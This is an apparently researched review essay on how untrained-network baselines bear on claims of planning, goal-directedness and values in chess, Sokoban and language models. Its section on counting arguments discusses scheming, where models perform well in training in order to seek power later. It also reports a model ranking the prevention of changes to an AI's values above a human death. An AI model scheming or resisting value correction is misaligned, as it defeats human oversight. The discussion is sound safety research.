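*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) found that Leela's look-ahead doesn't always decide its move. The researchers applied the network's output stage to the activations after each layer, which shows what move it would choose if the remaining layers contributed nothing. In some puzzles, this gave the winning move at a middle layer but a different move at the final layer. After applying filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they had 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles".

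Signs of look-ahead remained. Probes found the third move in the forgotten puzzles with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. Probes on randomly initialised networks also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the drop may come from the puzzles themselves. Removing the single attention weight again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of cases.

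About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% Leela replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues compared the layers on standard measures of king safety and threats, and found that later layers increasingly favoured safe play. They then shifted the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

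That number may overstate how many hidden solutions the shift recovered. In a general collection of puzzles, the same shift solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but also 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The winning move in a puzzle is often a sacrifice, so any push towards aggressive play will help, whether or not the network had already found the answer. The difference between these two rates is better evidence for an override than the original number.

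Imitation of bad examples doesn't explain the errors either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average. Training therefore produced both the look-ahead and the preference for safety, and the two conflict in rare positions. A wrong move doesn't prove that the network failed to look ahead, because it may look ahead and not act on the result.

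### A Sokoban agent's routes

Bush and colleagues looked for all three parts of planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent learned from rewards alone, without a separate model to predict the effects of its moves. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3% of new levels.

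The agent's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 activations per square in each of three layers. Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent might plan with two concepts for each square: the direction from which it will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each concept has five possible values, the four directions and "never".

A linear probe that reads one square's activations has 32 × 5 = 160 weights, and one that reads a 3 × 3 patch has 1,440. Probes this small can't do much planning of their own. Bush and colleagues also trained baseline probes of the same shape on the raw observation, which records what is on each square.

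Most squares have the value "never", so plain accuracy would be misleading. The table uses macro F1, which gives each of the five values a score that drops with missed cases and false alarms, then averages the five scores. The averages come from the separate scores Bush and colleagues list for the second layer.

| Concept | Probe reads | Raw observation | Trained agent | Share of available gain |
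|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step onto the square | One square | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Agent's next step onto the square | 3 × 3 patch | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Next push of a box off the square | One square | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Next push of a box off the square | 3 × 3 patch | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The shares measure the gain over the raw observation, not over an untrained network. This baseline shows that the contents of a square and its neighbours aren't enough to predict the plan. But a probe on one square of the raw observation has no information about the rest of the board, while the agent's architecture carries information from the whole board to every square, even with random weights. The baseline score roughly doubled when the probe could read eight more squares, so an untrained agent would probably also score above the one-square baseline. It might still score far below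 the trained agent, because a route around walls and boxes depends on many squares in combination.

An untrained baseline needs careful setup because the labels come from the agent's own future behaviour. An untrained agent mostly wanders, so predicting its behaviour is a different task from predicting a trained agent's. A fairer design would run an untrained network on the boards from the trained agent's games and train the probe to predict the trained agent's moves.

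Bush and colleagues saved the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training and trained new probes on each checkpoint. The probes could read the two concepts early on, and their scores were still improving slightly after 50 million steps. Over the same period, the agent began to solve more levels when made to wait five steps before moving. These checkpoints are closer to an untrained baseline than the raw observation is. But each probe predicted the behaviour of its own checkpoint, so scores could have risen because the agent's plans became clearer or only because its play became more predictable.

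The waiting steps also provide evidence of evaluation. As the agent waited, the plans the probes decoded became more accurate. Bush and colleagues built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor the agent must enter later. The agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three waiting steps when it was 14 squares long. In the published examples, the decoded route grows backwards from the far end of the corridor, and the plan for the first push changes when the route reaches the entrance.

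The agent formed a new plan when the researchers added a wall across its planned route, but it sometimes kept its old plan when they removed a wall to open a shorter route. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often the agent revises a plan.

### Rhymes and later words in language models

Language models write one token at a time, but they could select a later word in advance. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested this on models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained linear probes on ordinary text to predict tokens several places ahead. Accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better in any layer of the three models tested than a baseline that used only each token's overall frequency. The probes predicted exact tokens, so the result doesn't rule out vaguer plans, such as the general direction of an argument.

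Rhyming couplets are a better place to look for planning, because the first line restricts how the second can end. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright", for example, a model might write "and hoped that dawn would end the night". Ma and Rui trained probes on the activations at the line break to predict the last word of the second line. That word came eight tokens later on average, yet the probes did far better than those on ordinary text.

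Word frequency is a weak baseline here because the word "fright" is already in the prompt. Even random attention passes some information about that word to the line break, and a probe can learn from examples which endings go with which words. The probe for Qwen3-32B had about 778 million weights but was trained on only 1,000 couplets. Testing on new couplets limits the benefit of memorising, but the same line endings and rhymes can recur.

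Ma and Rui also found that, in the largest models, probes did much better at the line break than at the positions after it. An untrained model might show some of the same difference, because the line break is nearly the same token in every prompt, so what varies in its activations comes from earlier words. At later positions, the embedding of the current word adds variation that may have nothing to do with the rhyme. The smaller models are a partial check on this, since the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters showed no clear difference between the line break and the next position. This suggests that architecture alone doesn't produce the difference.

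Activation patching showed that several models did not use the rhyme information that probes could read at the line break. Ma and Rui replaced the activations there with those from a prompt whose first line ended in another word, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the second line rhymed with the new word. Only one of the 14 models, Gemma-3-27B, responded strongly, with a rate of 63% at the best layer. In most of the others, patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme, but patching the line break hardly ever did.

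Even Gemma-3-27B may have stored only the sound that the line had to end with, not a chosen word. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set a stricter test in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They looked for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that promote a particular later word. A feature counts as part of a plan if suppressing it early changes the next token and at least one other token before the later word, and also removes the later word.

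Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it produced a line ending in "a crunchy habit". No feature passed their test for planning. The features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before the word appeared, so the model seems to have improvised its rhyme. They contrast this with earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active before the model began the line.

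Gemma-2-2B sometimes did plan on programming tasks. In one task, which was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, a feature for the later "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that leads to it. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and its program failed. Nainani and colleagues compared this fine-tuned model with its base model, which also planned but less effectively. Their comparison concerns what fine-tuning added and doesn't include a model without pretraining.

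Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided probes because a probe's own learning can distort the result. They compressed the activations of small transformers trained on several tasks into a small set of codes, then measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another. For text from an artificial grammar, the link between the prompt's codes and the model's later states fell to about a fifth of its initial strength after ten tokens. When the task was to find a path through a graph, the link stayed strong for later steps.

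An analysis without a probe still needs an untrained baseline. A network computes its earlier and later states from the same prompt, so the codes can share information even if the weights are random.

The second measure has a better built-in comparison. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. When a model trained on next-token prediction gave one correct path, the prompt's codes held 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio was 1.45. An untrained network would pass along the links of all three paths without favouring the correct ones, so its ratio should be close to 1, which would be simple to check.

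Of these three studies, one used word frequencies and other positions as baselines, one used a base model, and one used decoy paths. Each baseline rules out a particular alternative explanation, but none shows how much an untrained transformer would reveal about later tokens.

### Steering towards a chosen plan

Random layers often preserve enough information for a probe to succeed. Making a network carry out a plan the researcher has chosen is harder, because later layers have to respond to the plan correctly.

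Suppose a probe on an untrained Sokoban agent found a direction in the activations that correlates with pushing a box left. Adding this direction would change the scores of the agent's four moves, but in ways unrelated to the label "left". The intended move would get the highest score about one time in four. If a route needed ten correct moves and each was an independent guess, the agent would have about a one in a million chance of following it.

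Bush and colleagues steered their trained agent in 200 levels where it could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one. It normally took the short path. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short path, and its direction for stepping onto a square to the first square of the long path. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long path. They did the same with 200 levels in which the agent could push a box along a short or a long route.

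Such an intervention might succeed simply because any disturbance could put the agent off the short path, after which a competent agent would finish the level by the only other route. To measure this effect, the researchers repeated the interventions with random directions of similar size. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Layer | Agent's path, probe directions | Agent's path, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
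|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Disruption accounts for part of the effect, since random directions succeeded in about 30% of attempts in five of the six comparisons. For the agent's path, results varied widely between the five sets of random directions, so some must have worked often and others rarely. The probe's directions still did much better. At layer 3, they succeeded in 99% of attempts for the agent's path, compared with 28% for random directions. The evidence is much weaker for the box's route at layer 1, where they succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 31% for random directions.

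A further test used 200 levels that the agent never solved without waiting, because it made the obvious push and blocked a corridor. Adding the direction for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box aside, let the agent solve some of these levels. General damage would not easily explain this improvement. But a random disturbance could also prevent the bad first push, and at layer 2 the direction for pushing the box aside did no better than random ones.

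Disruption is a less plausible explanation for Ma and Rui's rhymes. Damaging the activations could easily spoil a rhyme, but it would rarely make the line rhyme with a specific new word. When they replaced the activations at the last word with zeros, or with activations from an unrelated sentence, the second line almost never rhymed with the new word.

They also traced the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the line break. Changing only the output of these heads produced the new rhyme in 57% of cases, and changing random heads never did. All these rates come from only five pairs of prompts, so the exact values are uncertain.

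Interventions that only remove something are more open to the objection. The chess experiments lowered the probability of a correct move, which almost any damage could do, so their value as evidence comes from the much smaller effects at other squares and in other heads. Nainani and colleagues' test requires a word to disappear, which damage could also cause. They label a case "can't say" if the steered output is nonsense, but damage could also break a program while leaving its text readable.

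Sandmann and colleagues chose the best steering strength for a learned direction representing the opponent's threats on half of the puzzles and tested it on the other half, then did the same for 50 random directions. Steering against the learned direction raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, well above what the random directions achieved. Giving the random directions the same choice of strengths matters, because otherwise the learned direction would have more chances to succeed.

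A learned direction may have more effect than a random control because it lies where activations normally vary, and later layers may be more sensitive to changes there, whatever the direction represents. A stricter control would add the learned direction for a different plan at the same strength. If adding the direction for "left" makes a box go left, and adding the one for "right" makes it go right from the same square, greater sensitivity can't explain the difference.

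## Untrained policies and goals inferred from behaviour

Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour depends on what an agent without that goal would have done. Most measures assume that such an agent picks every action at random, but an untrained network often behaves very differently.

### Untrained policies repeat themselves

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each state. When a network serves as the policy, similar states usually produce similar outputs, even if the weights are random. Because the agent moves only a little at each step, its next state resembles the last one, so an untrained network tends to choose the same action again.

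Suppose an agent in a corridor has to move ten cells to the right in ten steps, each going left or right. A policy that moves uniformly at random succeeds once in 1,024 tries. A policy that picks one direction at random and repeats it succeeds half the time. An observer who sees ten moves to the right and assumes that goalless agents move uniformly at random will conclude that this behaviour is 1,024 times more likely from an agent that wants to go right than from a goalless one. If goalless agents instead repeat one direction, the ratio is only two, which is far too small to infer a goal.

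A very simple untrained network falls between these extremes. It goes right whenever wx + b is positive, where w and b are random numbers from a normal distribution and x is the agent's position, which rises from 0 to 0.9 over the ten decisions. The agent makes all ten moves to the right if b and 0.9w + b are both positive, which happens in 38% of draws. If the positions run from 0 to 9 instead, the figure is 27%. Even the scale of the input changes the baseline, so researchers need to run the untrained network to find it.

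Adamczyk (2025), in *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies*, proved that smooth policies start out in nearly straight lines. Let s₀ be the starting state, sₜ the state after t steps and c the first action, treated as a displacement. Then

|(sₜ − s₀) − ct| ≤ ½ δ Lₐ L_π t²

Here δ is the longest possible step, L_π limits how fast the policy's action can change with the state, and Lₐ limits how much a change in action can alter the next state. The proof assumes that the environment doesn't push nearby states apart. After t steps the agent is at most δt from its start, so its action has changed by at most L_π δt. Summing the effects of these changes over the steps gives the t² term.

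If δ, Lₐ and the length of c are all 1 and L_π is 0.01, the agent's position after ten steps is within 0.5 of the point ten units straight ahead. After 200 steps, the allowed error is as large as the distance, so the guarantee is no longer useful.

In simulations, ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 256 units moved in nearly straight lines at first. Adamczyk compared them with agents that draw a new random network at every step, which wandered instead. The difference was clearest when a barrier with a narrow gap blocked the way. The ordinary networks often missed the gap, while the wandering agents got through, but slowly.

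An untrained baseline is therefore harder to beat than random moves when the target is straight ahead, as in the corridor, and easier to beat when reaching the target requires turning.

### How two measures of goal-directedness treat an untrained network

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A utility function U assigns a value to each outcome, and an agent is goal-directed towards U to the extent that assuming it pursues U helps to predict its actions. For an agent that makes a series of decisions, the measure is

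MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, aₜ is its action in state sₜ, and n is the number of available actions. π_β is a model agent, and β sets how reliably it pursues U. For a single decision, it chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). It acts at random when β = 0, nearly always picks the best action when β is large and positive, and nearly always picks the worst when β is large and negative.

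In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model agent predicts the mouse's moves with an average log probability of −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum.

The baseline term, log(1/n), represents a uniformly random choice. In the corridor, if utility is the agent's final position, an agent that always goes right gets the maximum score of 10 × 0.69, or 6.9. An agent that always goes left gets the same score, because MEG counts minimising utility as equally goal-directed. Both policies therefore reach the maximum without any training. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version of MEG that gives utility-minimising agents a negative score.

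The mouse's task is harder to pass by accident, because a mouse that always goes right scores 0. But an untrained network may happen to respond to the cheese. Suppose the network goes right when ws + b is positive, where s is −1 if the cheese is on the left and 1 if it is on the right, and w and b are again random. Half of such networks ignore the cheese, a quarter always approach it and a quarter always avoid it. Each network that always approaches or always avoids the cheese scores 0.69, so the average for untrained networks is 0.35. The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19.

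Researchers could address this without changing MEG's formula by computing MEG for many untrained copies of the agent and reporting how many score as high as the trained one. Testing in more varied situations would also help, since a random network is unlikely to respond correctly to all of them.

MacDermott and colleagues make part of this argument. In a small grid world, the best policy's goal-directedness score fell as they enlarged the goal region, and they explain that success is weaker evidence of a goal when more policies achieve it. They also warn that if the researcher allows enough utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for pursuing its own actions. An untrained language model that always outputs its most probable token would therefore appear perfectly directed towards producing its own meaningless text.

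Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that measures like MEG confuse goal-directedness with capability. Their own measure is

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R_c] − E[R₀])

R is the agent's total reward, R₀ is the reward of an agent that chooses actions uniformly at random, and R_c is the highest reward the agent's capabilities would allow. This measure has the same form as the share of available gain used for probes, with R₀ in place of the untrained network's score and R_c in place of a perfect score.

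The study tested eight language models, available in early 2025, on stacking blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks after taking noisy measurements of their heights. A separate test of measuring skill gave an estimate of R_c, the average height that skill would allow. With five blocks between 5 and 10 cm high, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm and a tower of the tallest two averages 17.5 cm. If a model's measuring skill would allow 17.2 cm but its towers average 16.3 cm, it gains 1.3 cm over random choice out of a possible 2.2 cm, a score of 0.59. Most of the models scored below 1 on this task, often because they took fewer measurements than when measuring was the whole task.

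An agent with a fixed habit, such as always stacking the first two blocks, also averages 15 cm and scores 0, because the heights are new in every trial. Random actions are therefore an adequate baseline when the task changes in this way.

An untrained language model would not even show a habit, since random tokens almost never form a valid command. Everitt and colleagues left out runs in which a model failed to complete the task, so an untrained model would probably get no score. Their measure can show how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal in the prompt, but not that training instilled a goal. They say they did not measure directedness towards goals from fine-tuning.

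A third definition, from Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), would be the easiest to adapt. It divides the probability of drawing a given policy from those that are nearly optimal for some random reward by the probability of drawing it from all policies. Replacing the second probability with the chance that an untrained network produces the policy would build the baseline into the definition.

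### Untrained controls for a simulated fly

Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) ran untrained policies as controls in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*. They studied what might drive fruit flies that walk in the dark without a task. In earlier recordings, activity in one brain region weakly predicted whether a fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later.

The researchers trained simulated flies with 20 kinds of internal reward, such as rewards for surprise or variety, and no external reward. They then placed each fly, without sight or smell, on a virtual ball and trained linear probes to predict its turns from the network's activations over the same time window. DIAYN, which rewards an agent for learning a set of skills that lead to distinguishable situations, best matched the real flies. Turning bias in the table is the logarithm of the ratio of right turns to left turns,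 so 0 means no preference.

| Agent | Accuracy in predicting turns | Mean turning bias | Spread of turning bias (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 0.17 | 1.90 |
| DIAYN, trained | 82.1% | −0.37 | 2.27 |
| DIAYN, untrained | 53.9% | −0.05 | 0.34 |
| Four other untrained policies | 49.8–55.8% | −0.12 to 0.02 | 0.23–0.39 |

The untrained policies are closer than DIAYN to the flies' mean turning bias. But the untrained policies hardly differ from one another, while individual flies differ greatly (one made 543 right turns and 27 left turns). Someone who compared only the means would have concluded that no training was needed. Training also often made the match worse. Nine of the 20 methods produced agents that never turned or turned in only one direction.

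These untrained policies behave much more like the uniformly random agent than like the one that repeats itself. The last layer's starting weights are about 140 times smaller in scale than those of most other layers, which makes the seven possible actions almost equally likely, and the agent picks among them at random. If it always took the top-scoring action, the same network might well repeat itself. An untrained control should therefore turn outputs into actions the same way the trained agent does.

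A probe on trained DIAYN's activations gained 61% of the available accuracy over a probe on its untrained copy. The gain was only 14% over a probe on the raw signals from the simulated body, which reached 79.1% accuracy. DIAYN kept one skill for each half-hour run, and the probe's training and test examples came from the same runs, so a probe could do well by identifying the skill and predicting its usual direction. The comparison is good evidence that training produced lasting habits, but weaker evidence that the agent represents a particular turn many seconds ahead.

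### Random networks favour simple functions

Repeating one action is a very simple rule, and many random networks tend towards simple rules in general. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drew up to ten billion sets of random weights for a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. If all were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly all produce different functions.

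In fact, some functions came up again and again. The curve that fits the results gives the most common function a probability of about 1%, and implies that probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions were all simple, in the sense that a compression program could shorten the list of their outputs a great deal. This fits a general bound,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is an estimate of the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the architecture.

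Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, explain why the bias towards simple functions has to be so strong. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so a function picked uniformly at random would nearly always be complex. If each function's probability shrinks as 2⁻ᴷ, this cancels the growth in their number, and simple functions as a group are about as likely as complex ones.

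Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random, each with equal probability, would be expected to perform at chance on the other half. The trained networks did much better than that when the target was simple. When the initial weights of a tanh network were made eight times larger, the bias towards simple functions weakened and the trained networks made more errors on simple targets.

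The bias toward simple functions depends on the network's design. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) found it in random networks whose units set negative sums to zero, at any depth or weight size. Random networks built from tanh or sine units computed complicated functions when the weights were large. An untrained GPT-2, given one random token and made to output its top-scoring token at each step, produced fairly simple, compressible sequences, much as the corridor agent repeats its move.

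A simple function can differ from the intended one. Teney and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits next to a coloured band that also indicated the correct answer. Networks with the strongest bias towards simplicity relied on the colour.

### Counting arguments about goals

These results bear on a well-known argument about which goals training will produce. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of the argument, which is that a draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys will probably be an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. In the AI version, the Xs are goals that would be bad for people and the Ys are goals compatible with human survival.

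Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers the argument that training could produce schemers, models that perform well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. Many long-term goals could motivate this strategy, but few goals would make a model behave well for its own sake, so there seem to be more possible schemers than non-schemers. Carlsmith draws on this and several other arguments to estimate a probability of about 25% that training would produce substantial scheming in a somewhat better than human-level model that is coherently goal-directed and understands its situation.

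Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that counting arguments would also predict that neural networks fail on new data. Of the functions that fit the training examples, far more fail on new data than generalise, yet trained networks usually generalise. They conclude that nobody should treat all possible goals as equally likely. They also doubt that a network has goals separate from its behaviour.

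Counts from the experiments with seven inputs support the first objection. Nearly all the functions that fit the training half fail on the other half, but they take up so little of the space of weights that networks seldom learn them. Counting possible goals therefore doesn't show which one training will produce. A sound argument would have to use the fraction of weight settings that leads to each goal.

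Defenders have two good replies. First, researchers spent decades finding architectures that generalise, and Teney and colleagues suggest that popular components are popular because they suit real data. No comparable search has selected architectures for good goals. Second, most defenders don't need to assume that goals are strictly equally likely. They claim only that if many kinds of goal would earn high reward, scheming should be taken seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it. The objection doesn't refute this weaker claim, but the claim doesn't give a probability of scheming.

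Simplicity bias makes an elaborate, finely specified goal less likely, but it can also make an unintended goal more likely than the intended one. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. Going right is a simpler rule than finding the coin, and both earned the same reward in training.

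Measuring the relevant fraction is becoming possible for small networks. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates how likely random weights are to land in the region around a trained network where behaviour stays nearly the same. This region shrinks as training proceeds, and it is smaller for networks that overfit or were deliberately trained to generalise badly.

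If schemers resembled those last networks, this would count against the argument, but nobody has measured the region for a network with a known hidden goal. The method also covers only one neighbourhood, while the same behaviour may occur in many separate parts of the space. The paper suggests a better quantity, the share of starting points from which training produces a given behaviour. For the goals that fine-tuning gives a language model, those starting points are pretrained models rather than random weights.

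## Values inferred from language models' choices and activations

Researchers can ask a language model which of two outcomes it would prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, which included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid that devastates the Earth. They concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

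### From choices to a utility function

In each prompt, the researchers described two outcomes, labelled A and B, and told the model to answer with one letter. They usually asked ten times, then swapped the outcomes and asked ten more times. Here, "prefer" means only that the model picked an outcome more often across both orders.

They then fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. In their version the score varies from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is then

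P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x 84% of the time.

Larger models chose more decisively and produced fewer cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples were cyclic. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices on new pairs better.

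The paper mainly compared smaller models with larger ones. Two of the tests used a different baseline, random utilities in one and unrealistic probabilities in the other. The paper included no untrained network, and no base model either, since all the models it lists are chat models.

### Three choosers without values

Some simple choosers have no values by construction, and their scores on these tests are easy to work out.

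If a chooser flips a coin for every answer, a quarter of all triples of outcomes will be cyclic on average, because the three comparisons have eight possible patterns of answers and two of those are cycles. If the chooser answers the same comparison twenty times, the answers will rarely split evenly. The more frequent option gets 59% of them on average, which could be mistaken for a weak preference.

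Another chooser always answers A. Across both orders, it picks each outcome exactly half the time, so it looks indifferent between all of them. The probability of a cycle computed from these percentages is again a quarter.

A third chooser assigns each outcome a fixed random number and always picks the outcome with the higher number. It is completely decisive, and its choices never form a cycle. A chooser that always picks the outcome with the longer description is equally consistent. It prefers the asteroid to the fall in poverty, and the fall in poverty to the kayak.

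| Chooser | Average share of answers for the favoured option | Cyclic triples | Fitted utilities' accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 59% | 25% | 50% |
| Always A | 50% | 25% | Nothing to predict |
| Fixed random scores | 100% | 0% | Close to 100% |

The largest models' choices contain few cycles, which rules out that they are choosing at random or always answering "A". But a model that gave each option a fixed random score and chose the higher one would also avoid cycles, so transitivity alone can't show that a model has learned values.

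An untrained language model might even behave like the chooser with fixed scores. Suppose its log odds of answering A over B are a(x) + b(y) + c, where x is the first outcome, y is the second and c is a constant bias towards one letter. Averaging over both orders cancels the bias and leaves log odds for x over y of

½ [(a(x) − b(x)) − (a(y) − b(y))]

Each outcome now has a fixed score, a − b, so the preferences can't form a cycle. If the score is 0.2 for a kayak and −0.1 for a horse, the model prefers the kayak by 0.15. Such a sum is a plausible first approximation because random attention roughly averages its input tokens. With a large c, nearly all the sampled letters would be the same, and the network would look like the chooser that always answers A. A researcher who read the exact probabilities instead of sampling letters could find complete and transitive preferences in an untrained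 network.

### What fixed scores cannot imitate

Three other kinds of evidence are more informative: what the preferences are about, whether they stay the same when the prompt is reworded, and whether they appear in the model's other behaviour.

The content of the ranking is the easiest part to check. Random scores would put the asteroid above the fall in poverty half the time, and scores from two different networks would typically correlate at only about 0.04, positive or negative, across 500 outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, and suggested that overlapping pretraining data was the cause. If so, the ranking came from training, whether or not it should be called a set of values.

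To test stability, the researchers changed the punctuation, the option labels and the phrasing of the question, translated the prompts, and placed them after long software engineering logs. The resulting utilities correlated strongly with the originals, while random utilities did not. But random utilities are a weak baseline. The chooser that picks the longer description would pass too, because these edits rarely change which description is longer. A better test would shorten some of the long outcome descriptions and lengthen some of the short ones.

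To test whether the fitted utilities influence other behaviour, the researchers asked the models open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This connects two kinds of answer, but both are stated preferences about the same paintings, and a habit of naming the most famous painting could produce both.

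A test with gambles is harder to pass without real preferences. The utility of a 50% chance of $100 should be halfway between the utilities of $100 and nothing, and larger models came closer to this. A model that gave each description a random score would fail. The chooser that always answers A would pass because all of its utilities are equal, so this test is only useful for models that also choose decisively.

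A related test used 20 scenarios in which one situation makes another more likely, such as working hard and getting a promotion. In larger models, the utility of the earlier situation fitted the utilities of its likely outcomes. The fit was worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. This comparison is a good control because random scores would fit equally badly with realistic and unrealistic probabilities.

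### When the question changes

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much language models' answers about values depend on question format. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and either reversed the order of the answer options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between human answers from 15 countries. In a second experiment, models compared job application letters written in contrasting cultural styles. Asking the models for reasons before their ratings significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions.

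They also revisited the most widely quoted result of *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o again ranked the countries when they forced it to favour one or the other, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison when they added that option.

Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, writing that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly even though its choices as a whole reveal one. They also have a good answer to the charge that forced choices create preferences where none exist. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A in both orders. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000. Always answering A therefore seems to be how it expresses indifference in a forced choice, and averaging over both orders gives each option 50%. If GPT-4o were also indifferent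 between countries, its forced choices should have averaged to an even split.

So there probably is a consistent tilt, but the exchange rate can make a small tilt look enormous. The researchers fitted the utility of saving N lives in a country as a·ln N + b. If two countries have the same a, their lives trade at a rate of

exp((b₁ − b₂) / a)

If a is 0.3 and the values of b differ by 0.69, the exchange rate is ten to one. With variances of 1, though, the model would pick the favoured country only 69% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal, and would pick ten lives over one in the same country equally often. A large exchange rate can therefore come from low sensitivity to numbers as well as from a strong bias between countries.

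In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. Across 50 outcomes, the rankings from different tasks had an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. That ratio exaggerates the variation, because sampling noise alone would separate the highest and lowest of five estimates. On average, the rates from two tasks differed by a factor of 1.55.

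The broad order, with lives above money and money above debt, is as stable as defenders of emergent values would expect. But the details that attracted most attention, such as how a model ranks human lives in different regions or its own preservation, are among the least stable. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none otherwise. The study can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change only in its prediction of what such an essay should contain.

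*Utility Engineering* contains an example of this ambiguity. To place models on a political map, the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular politician and fitted utilities to its answers. The simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities correlated at 0.98 with the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's and at 0.13 with the simulated Donald Trump's. The same weights produced very different preferences depending on the name in the prompt, so a fitted utility function may describe whichever character the model is writing. Defenders can reply that the default character's preferences still matter because it is the one most users meet.

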